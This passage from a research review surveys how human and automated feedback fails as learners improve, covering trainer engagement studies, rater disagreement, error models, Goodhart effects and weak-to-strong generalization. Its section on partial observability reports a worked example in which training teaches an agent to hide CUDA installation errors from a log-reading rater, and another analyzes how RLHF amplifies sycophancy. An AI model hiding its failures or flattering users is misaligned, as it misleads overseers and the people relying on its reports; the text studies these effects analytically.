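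The Pac-Man study also compared people with a program whose single strategy won every game. Learners trained on the program's feedback scored lower on average than those trained on people's, with 444 against 462 on one board and 372 against 413 on another. The program marked some good moves as bad because they weren't the ones it would have made. A teacher that always wins can still hold a learner back if it penalizes good moves that differ from its own.

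### Getting trainers to give more feedback

Designers can also try to stop feedback from thinning out. The Tetris programs that made deliberate mistakes to regain their trainers' attention ended up playing worse. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues gave trainers more information instead. They recruited people online to train a TAMER agent at Tetris as often as they liked over seven days, and analyzed data from 51 of them.

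Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move. The uncertainty bar measured how much the current board differed from boards that had already received feedback, so the trainer could lower it by pressing either feedback key, even if the judgment was wrong. The table combines the final scores with the feedback figures that Li, Hung and colleagues first reported in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*.

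| Chart shown to trainers | Amount of feedback compared with no chart | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Agent's score | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts significantly increased feedback, but neither significantly changed final performance (p = 0.27 for the score chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). Li and colleagues still conclude that the score chart improved the agents and the uncertainty chart made them worse. The trends were consistent throughout training, but with groups this small they could be due to chance. The study provides good evidence that a fivefold increase in feedback need not produce a better learner.

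Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty chart distracted trainers, who pressed keys to shrink the bar even when they had no opinion about the move. To test this, they replaced some of the silences in the records of trainers who had seen no chart with random praise or punishment. Replacing 25% of them produced agents about as weak and as "certain" as those from the uncertainty group. Guessing at that rate could therefore explain the result, though this doesn't prove that the real trainers were guessing. The test also suggests that trainers with no opinion are more useful when they stay silent than when they feel obliged to respond.

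Timing may matter too. The agents made nearly all their improvement in the first 600 moves, but trainers who saw the uncertainty chart kept giving feedback for thousands more, when the agents had stopped improving and had little left to learn from it.

Even accurate feedback can be too frequent. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach targets. A program acted as the teacher. When it flagged a move that took the hand farther from the target, the arm undid the move and tried another. The researchers varied how often the teacher checked a move, from never to 99% of the time.

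The best checking frequency changed during training, in different directions for different arms. For a four-joint arm, near-constant checking cut the failure rate by about 50 percentage points early on, compared with no checking, but the lowest failure rate it reached was about 3 points higher. For a seven-joint arm, near-constant checking was much worse than none for much of training, though slightly better by the end. When the fastest learners were missing 10% of targets, the failure rate with near-constant checking was about 81 points higher than with none. Harnack and colleagues suggest that a learner under constant correction rarely gets into bad positions, so it doesn't learn how to recover from them when it is on its own.

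### Requesting feedback when progress stalls

If the right amount of feedback changes over time, the learner could request it only when needed. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a rule, called SPARQ. The learner requests feedback if its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before making another request, and the total number of requests is capped.

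SPARQ was tested only in simulation, on a robot arm learning to pick up a cube. A program took the human's place and supplied a corrective action on request.

| When the learner requested help | Share of request budget used | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
| At every step | 26.6% | 100% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 13.2% | 100% |
| At random | 12.6% | 100% |

SPARQ halved the amount of feedback without reducing final performance, but so did requesting help at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika say this is because the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than the method that asked at random. The final results support asking less often, but they don't show that detecting stalls is a good way to choose when to ask.

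SPARQ also depends on a reliable measure of progress. In the simulation, the learner could use its distance from the cube or its total reward. If its only measure were a person's praise, policy-dependent feedback would be a problem. Praise fades as a learner masters a task, which would look like a stall, so the learner would request the most help when it needed it least.

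## Studies of experts and raters marking work near or above their own level

The people who trained Cobot, Sophie and the cartoon dogs could all recognize good behavior, but people who rate translations, medical answers or business plans can't always recognize good work. Rating also gets harder as the work improves, because the remaining mistakes tend to be hard to see.

### Text that passed for human

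The cleanest test of this would give the same raters steadily better work. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) came close. The researchers paid 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read five texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. Half saw human writing mixed with output from the language model GPT-2, and the other half saw it mixed with output from its much larger successor, GPT-3. No reader saw output from both models, but the researchers recruited everyone by the same rules and gave both models the same prompts.

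| Averages over stories, news and recipes | Readers of GPT-2 | Readers of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Texts judged to be human | 60% | 65% |
| Answers given as "definitely" | 51% | 50% |

Readers' accuracy fell to chance with GPT-3, the better model, but their confidence barely changed. A laboratory that judged its raters by how confident they sounded would have had no warning of the drop. Agreement between readers was low for GPT-2 and close to zero for GPT-3.

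The readers' explanations suggest why. In a sample of 150 comments on GPT-3, remarks about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as remarks about content. GPT-3 was already fluent, so these features did little to distinguish its writing from a person's, and readers disagreed about whether the same features indicated a human or a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three short forms of training. The best was practice on three texts with the answers explained, which raised accuracy from 50% to 55%. Readers' confidence rose more than their accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers going from 50% to 65%.

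Identifying the author is a different task from judging quality, so a reader who can't tell who wrote an answer might still pick the more useful of two. But the raters' habit of relying on surface features that are no longer informative does carry over to rating.

### Translations that only professionals could rank

Machine translation allows a more direct test of quality because a bilingual professional can point to each mistake. Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-marked news translations from a 2020 machine translation contest in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, some by people and some by machines. Professional translators highlighted every error they found. A translation usually lost five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Crowd workers gave the same translations an overall score from 0 to 6.

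The table shows four of the ten sets for Chinese to English.

| Translation | Professionals' error score (lower is better) | Professionals' rank | Crowd workers' score | Crowd workers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 3.43 | 1 | 5.09 | 2 |
| Human B | 3.62 | 2 | 5.03 | 7 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.03 | 3 | 5.04 | 5 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.34 | 7 | 5.11 | 1 |

The professionals rated the human translations clearly higher in both language pairs. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between any of the ten, and all their average scores for Chinese to English fell between 4.83 and 5.11. Marking individual errors was not the only reason the professionals did better, because a separate group of professionals who used the crowd's 0-to-6 scale also ranked every human translation first. However, that group gave three ratings per sentence while the crowd gave one, which would have made the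 professionals' averages less noisy.

Some of the weaker raters' errors followed a pattern. One of the German translations was a paraphrase, in which linguists had moved as far as they could from the usual wording. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the contest's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to less skilled raters preferring literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. If they are right, a learner trained on such ratings could learn to translate word for word.

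Many automatic scoring formulas matched the professionals' rankings better than the contest's human ratings did. Once the work is good enough, ratings from careless or unqualified people can be a worse training signal than a formula.

Expertise did not guarantee reliable judgments either. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) re-examined a claim that a Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators. When the raters, all professionals, compared single sentences for accuracy of meaning, they chose the machine's version 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference that could easily be chance. When they compared whole articles, they chose the human's version 104 times and the machine's 74.

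In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice the inconsistency. Läubli and colleagues had no answer key, so they assumed that the human translations were better, and the preference for them on whole articles was only modestly significant (p < 0.05). The translation systems are also long out of date. But the same problem will arise whenever a rater sees only part of a large piece of work, such as one file from a program.

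### Experts who agree only loosely

Experts agree only loosely about differences between answers that other raters may miss. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to write 413 problems drawn from cases they had worked on. Six language models answered each problem, and two experts in the field independently rated every answer without knowing which model had produced it. They scored each answer on five qualities, marked it against a checklist by the problem's author, and ranked the answers by preference.

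The two experts ordered about two in three pairs of answers the same way. Their preference rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 1 means the same order for every pair and 0 means the same order for half of them. Each expert's own ranking, scores and checklist marks matched each other much better, at 0.67 to 0.77. So the experts were not marking at random, although someone who likes an answer may mark it up on everything.

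Much of this disagreement averages out over enough problems. About 100 problems were sufficient to separate each model from the one ranked just below it at p < 0.01.

The models had probably not surpassed these raters. On 33 problems, experts also wrote answers, and raters who didn't know the source passed 92.4% of those answers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 56.9% of the full set. The gap is probably inflated, because the people who wrote the human answers had also written the problems and the checklists, and had rewritten their problems, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model missed at least 40% of the checklist. EuroExec is good evidence that expert ratings of open-ended work are noisy even when the experts still outperform the models, but it can't show whether agreement gets worse once the models surpass them.

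*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how agreement varies with answer quality. HealthBench is a collection of AI answers to medical questions, and physicians judge whether each answer meets a given criterion. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they split on 22.5% of them. Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time, the overall rate, would have split on about 35%.

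Physicians agreed most about clearly good or bad answers and split most over middling ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, so any answer that two physicians split on counts as middling. When they left out the judgment in question, some of the effect remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

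If the pattern holds, agreement between physicians could rise again as models' answers improve from middling to good. Higher agreement would not by itself show that the answers were good, because two physicians also agree when both miss a subtle error.

### Disagreements about standards and about facts

Two physicians may disagree because one has the facts wrong, or because one will tolerate more risk than the other. A better-informed rater could correct a factual error, but a disagreement about standards may involve no error, and a majority vote settles it only by discarding the minority's standard.

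Experts agreed better on the EuroExec checklists, where the problem's author had fixed the criteria, than on the five general qualities (correlations of 0.52 and 0.29). So some of the disagreement was probably about what makes a good answer. But experts still differed a good deal when they were given the criteria.

Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but this distinction and length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. The three AI models that classified the criteria also often disagreed about which type each one was.

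Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Type of medical question | Cases in which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no settled answer, perhaps because they could all recognize a response that admitted the uncertainty. They disagreed more when the question left something out, possibly because each filled the gap differently. Clearer questions would help here more than better raters would, although missing information too explained only 3.4% of the variation.

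Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, and nothing the researchers measured predicted it. Some of it may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

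### Teachers who let a wrong mark stand

Experts can also let through errors that they know enough to catch. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, worth 8, or one, worth 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an AI system. They then asked what mark the work deserved.

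| Suggested mark | Average error when a colleague suggested it | Average error when an AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark in place if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in error at 22% after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds and other differences. The unadjusted difference between the averages is about 14%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no significant difference.

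The AI label had a small effect compared with the errors that teachers made in every group. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers removed only about half of that error when the mark was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, even though they had a list showing what the work was worth. They may have anchored on the suggested mark. Some may also have thought that a student with one correct answer deserved more than 2.

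The experiment shows that some experts defer more to an AI than to a colleague. It had no group of teachers who marked the work without a suggestion, so it can't establish *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's verdict when the person would have done better alone.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is doubtful because they asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

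The result applies most directly to raters who see an AI's verdict before giving their own, and less to raters who compare two answers without a suggestion. Because the right mark was easy to work out, the result doesn't show what experts do at the limit of their knowledge.

Experts do not always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake when both draw on the same evidence.

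### Time and attention

Longer and more capable answers take longer to check. In EuroExec, answers averaged about 7,500 words, and rating all six for one problem took around five hours. Just to read them in that time, an expert would have to read 150 words a minute without a break, leaving no time to check claims or fill in the forms. The project took more than 4,000 hours of expert time and covered only 413 problems.

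The readers in Clark's study earned $1.25 for judging five texts. Clark and colleagues also tried to make readers engage more closely by asking them to rewrite each text to sound more human. They dropped the idea because fewer than 30% of participants stayed with the task and the researchers rejected over half of the submitted work. Raters paid at this rate may be willing to skim for surface faults but not to read as slowly as better work requires.

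Good work can also make raters less watchful, because they come to expect it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* gives some support to the idea that expectations matter. Participants classified samples with the help of an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. Of those warned about AI errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. People's recall of noticing errors is weak evidence that they caught them, and this AI was wrong often enough for most participants to notice. A rater who sees one serious error in several hundred good answers gets far fewer reminders to stay alert.

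### What people notice that AI judges miss

Expert time is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to automate the marking. *GDPval* (2025), for example, compares the work of industry experts and frontier models on economically valuable tasks, and it was released with an automated grader.

In EuroExec, an AI judge's rankings agreed more closely with those of individual experts (tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact, because the AI judge scored strong models higher and weak models lower than the experts did. But tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scale doesn't change.

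A better explanation is that the AI judge was more consistent. Suppose each expert's scores correlate at 0.6 with some underlying standard, and their errors are independent. Two experts' scores will then correlate at only 0.36, while a judge that applied the standard without noise would correlate at 0.6 with each expert. The AI judge may therefore be closer than any one expert to the standard the experts share. If that standard includes a bias, the judge will score well for reproducing it.

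Ordinary users can supply information that an AI judge doesn't have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing crucial step, in good answers to 500 difficult questions. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve each answer, with and without feedback about the error. The model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. In 1,000 real conversations, where the feedback came from users, it resolved 89% of the complaints with feedback and 70% without.

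A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, and Gemini chose that revision in just 54.6% of them. It could detect the errors when they were the only difference, since it almost always chose an original answer over the corrupted copy. It seems to have missed them when the two revisions also differed in other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style.

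For the real conversations, the judge chose the successful revision only 34% of the time. This figure is more striking but less reliable, because another AI rating determined which revisions had succeeded, and on real conversations that rating agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was good on the planted errors (0.81), but the "user" feedback there was written by an AI that knew exactly what was wrong. The study therefore provides strong evidence that being told where an error lies is valuable, but weaker evidence that real users reliably know where it lies.

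A user who has run the code or tried the recipe also knows something that a paid rater reading the answer does not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing the revisions was extremely hard for people too, because the answers were long and the subjects varied. Some of what users know is personal. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the first answer was not wrong. The researchers' filter classed just under half of the real complaints as applying to anyone who might ask the same question.

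Experts can contribute by defining what counts as good work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge of the news sources that chatbots cite. They interviewed experts, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted the judge until it matched the experts' labels. They also gave two AI coding agents a short description of the task and asked them to devise their own ways of rating sources. On new examples, the guided judge agreed with experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the unguided agents.

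Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind, and they describe the comparison as preliminary. The comparison also favored the guided judge, because only its developers could use expert labels to correct it and because "bad" sources included commercial content and state-controlled outlets, categories the unguided agents had never been shown. Those agents may have failed because they lacked the experts' definition, rather than because they couldn't identify a poor source. The guided judge and the agent that scored 0.03 both ran on Claude Code, so most of the difference between their scores came from the written standards and the calibration.

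## Mathematical models of how rater error biases learning

Researchers studying real raters can seldom tell random mistakes from systematic ones, because often nobody knows the right answer for certain. In a mathematical model, the researcher decides which output is better and what mistakes the rater makes, and can then calculate what the learner will learn.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that a share p of careful comparisons would favor answer A over answer B. Now let the rater press the wrong button with probability e, whatever the two answers are. The share of recorded choices that favor A becomes

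p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as the error rate e is below one half, an answer that careful raters prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. The mistakes only pull its share of wins toward 50%, which makes the preference harder to detect.

| Chance of a wrong press (e) | An 80% preference looks like | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6× |
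| 25% | 65% | 4× |
| 40% | 56% | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2e)². Wrong presses shrink the lean away from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of samples it takes to detect a lean grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a matching guarantee for a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their learner falls short of the best policy by an amount of order

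(1 / (1 − 2e)) · √(d / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of adjustable values in the policy.

The proof assumes that the error rate e is the same for every comparison and that the learner knows it. A learner that doesn't correct for wrong presses will still rank each pair correctly if it has enough data, but it will underestimate how much better the winner is. With 10% wrong presses, it estimates a true lead of 4.6 points in reward as 2.1, and a lead of 1.4 as 1.0.

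### How a learner can beat its teachers

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, the figure is about 98%.

A learner can get the same benefit without holding a vote. If it trains on single verdicts about many similar questions, about 70% of those verdicts will favor the same answer. A learner that reproduces this mixture will be right 70% of the time, like its teachers, but one that always gives the more common answer will be right nearly every time. *Transcendence* (2024) defines transcendence, for an ideal learner with unlimited data, as outperforming the best of the experts who produced the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compares the effect to the wisdom of crowds and adds that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

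The result depends mostly on that condition. Suppose instead that every rater gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and that each independently gets 87.5% of the rest right. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%.

### An unchanged rater and a better learner

A hypothetical rater catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The rater's skill stays the same while the learner improves.

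| Out of 1,000 outputs | Half are bad | 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected | 450 | 45 |
| Good outputs rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Rejections that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Approvals that are right | 90% | 99.4% |

Two in three rejections are now false alarms because there is so much more good work to reject by mistake. The same thing happens with automatic checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for made-up citations in papers. If about 2% of citations are made up, which the paper treats as realistic for a publication venue, only about 16% of the best independent checker's flags are correct.

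This is a serious problem if someone acts on every rejection, for instance by having the learner rewrite the output. Checking also improves accuracy less as the learner gets better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) considers a system that keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. In the long run, its accuracy equals the share of approved answers that are correct, so the gain is that share minus the learner's accuracy. For the rater in the table, the gain falls from 40 percentage points to 4.4.

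But the learner doesn't necessarily learn the wrong lesson. Good outputs still earn approval 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, so good work is better rewarded on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in a simplified model of training, the direction of learning depends only on the difference between these two rates:

J = (share of good outputs approved) − (share of bad outputs approved)

If J is above zero, bad outputs die out, and mistakes mainly affect how long this takes. If J is zero, the feedback pushes the learner in no particular direction. If J is below zero, bad outputs take over. The rater in the table has a J of 0.8 throughout. For a rater who errs equally often in both directions, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which the preferences shrank earlier.

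Training runs fit this picture fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. Nearly every setting had a single run, so small differences between settings mean little.

The result assumes that the rater's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) states explicitly. This is a strong assumption, because some wrong outputs are much more convincing than others. The rater will also probably catch a smaller share of errors as the remaining ones get harder to see. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 10% while the rater still rejects 10% of good work, J is zero. If it drops to 5%, perhaps because polished mistakes look better than careful answers, J is negative and training makes the learner worse.

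### Choosing the output with the best score

Systematic mistakes accumulate when a learner selects for high ratings. A simple model shows how much damage this does. Let each output's score be

score = quality + appeal

where appeal is anything that raises the rating without making the output better, such as length or a confident tone. The learner produces 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality and appeal both average zero, and their spreads are standard deviations.

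| Spread of quality | Spread of appeal | Correlation | Rise in score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.09 | −0.06 |

The rater is equally swayed by appeal in the top two rows. When outputs differ a lot in quality, selection achieves 89% of the gain that a perfect rater would. When they are nearly all equally good, it achieves only 37%, and most of the rise in score comes from appeal. A learner that has become consistently good may well be in the second case, since its answers can still vary in length and tone.

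In the bottom row, the better answers also tend to be less appealing, perhaps because they admit uncertainty. The score still goes up by more than a point, but quality falls below what picking an output at random would give.

These figures come from two facts about normal distributions. The largest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. And if quality and score are jointly normal, the average quality of outputs with a given score is that score multiplied by the covariance of quality and score, divided by the variance of the score. Writing q and a for the two spreads and ρ for the correlation, the expected quality of the chosen output is

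2.51 × (q² + ρqa) / √(q² + a² + 2ρqa)

The denominator is the spread of the scores, which is positive, so quality falls exactly when q² + ρqa is negative, or

ρ < −q / a

With spreads of 0.2 for quality and 0.5 for appeal, quality falls if the correlation between them is below −0.4. If the spread of quality shrinks to 0.05, the threshold rises to −0.1. A correlation can't go below −1, so quality can fall only if appeal varies more than quality does. Choosing from more than 100 outputs raises the 2.51 and makes any gain or loss in quality larger, but doesn't change its sign.

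Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same kind of expression for outputs that score above a rising threshold. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call the normal case "benign" because quality keeps rising with the threshold, even though score and quality become uncorrelated among the top outputs. But their result assumes that quality varies more than the error, which rules out the harmful case. That assumption is reasonable for a mediocre learner but doubtful when all of a learner's outputs are good.

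The model also assumes that the 100 outputs are independent draws, that appeal simply adds to quality in the rater's score, and that the rater has no other source of error. Selection happens once, so the learner doesn't go on to produce more outputs like the one selected. Quality and appeal are jointly normal, which makes extreme values of either very rare.

### Training pressure and rare outputs

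Some of these assumptions can go without changing the conclusion. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the usual way of training against a reward model, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. When β is small, the change in any trait of the answers is approximately

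β × (covariance of the trait with the reward)

If the trait is quality and the reward is quality plus appeal, this covariance is q² + ρqa. Quality therefore falls under the same condition as before, but the result no longer requires normal distributions, as long as training changes the model only slightly.

Shapira and colleagues apply their result to sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, a model that used to agree half the time will agree 73% of the time, while a model that used to agree 2% of the time will agree only 5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, but this holds only when training is gentle. With stronger training (β = 5), the model that used to agree 2% of the time will agree 75% of the time.

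Harder training also gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards. A reward model may score corrections higher than sycophantic answers on average but still give its few highest scores to sycophantic ones. Sycophancy would then fall under gentle training but could rise if the training were harder.

It therefore matters a great deal how often raters make enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the error in a measure is normally distributed. When the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors far more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when quality is low. As the required score rises, average quality falls to its minimum. They point out that researchers still need to find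 out how common such errors are in practice, so nobody yet knows which case describes human raters.

### Raters who see only part of the work

An unbiased rater can still be misled if they don't see everything the learner did. For example, professional translators who saw one sentence at a time could not notice that an app's name kept changing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a learner picks up from feedback like this.

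In their main example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, or with an extra instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. In one version of the example, the outcomes have these values:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
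|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | Driver success only | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Driver success and an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver success only | −5 |

The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0. But to the rater, a log showing only the driver success could mean either a hidden failure or an agent that stopped early. If the rater considers these equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. They therefore value the agent that hides errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training on this feedback produces an agent that hides its errors.

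To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. But too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that stopping after the drivers is the best choice. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4 and a visible attempt at −2.5. Because the rater can see the result of an attempt, the agent learns to try the installation even though it will probably fail.

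Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors "deceptive inflation" and the pointless attempt "overjustification". Both terms describe the policy's effect on the rater's estimates and don't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone. The paper's main theorem applies when the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that training selects must then either make the rater overestimate it more or give up real value so that the rater underestimates it less.

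The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that raters weigh the possible explanations sensibly, although their beliefs don't have to be correct. Real raters are less consistent, so Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

The problem also depends on the rater's beliefs staying fixed while the agent changes. It would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know that the agent always attempts CUDA and hides errors, and so would read the short log as a failure and value the agent at 3.0.

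An algorithm given the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for them. In simulations by Lang, Foote and colleagues, this correction led to the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. It failed in the first case above, where the installation succeeds half the time and the rater considers a hidden failure and an early stop equally likely. A successful installation produces the same log with either command, so no number of comparisons can show how the rater would value each success separately.

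### Learning past a weak teacher

The most hopeful theory concerns weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong learner trains on a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than that model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

learner's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The learner's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and the teacher's error is defined the same way. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained learner's predictions and the teacher's labels. The learner's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, so if the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the learner's error is at most 3.

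The proof is geometric. It treats everything the learner could represent as a flat surface and the teacher's labels as a point above it. Training moves the learner to the closest point on the surface, directly below the labels. The truth is also on the surface, so the three points form a right triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth equals the squared distance from the learner to the truth (the learner's error) plus the squared distance from the learner to the teacher (the misfit). For a curved region, the angle at the learner can be wider than 90 degrees, so the teacher's squared distance from the truth is at least that sum.

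This result requires that the learner can represent the truth and that any mixture of two functions it can learn is also learnable. The second condition holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the condition about mixtures.

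If the learner can't fully represent the truth, it may do worse than its teacher. For a broad class of simple learners, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the learner's gain over its teacher equals the part of the teacher's error that the learner can't reproduce, minus the part of the truth that it can't represent. In their example, the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two situations, but the learner's error is 3 if it can't reproduce the larger part of the teachers' error and 6 if it can. A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful it is to a particular learner.

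A test with film reviews shows the same dependence. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) used a crude teacher that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. A learner that only weighs individual words could copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more. Their learner was instead a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model that represents what sentences mean. A negative review that says "incredible" resembles other negative reviews, so the classifier can't easily copy the teacher's mistake on that review without also getting the others wrong.

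| Type of review | Teacher's error | Learner's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The learner corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The researchers' measurements had indicated that the mistakes on positive reviews had fewer correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh them.

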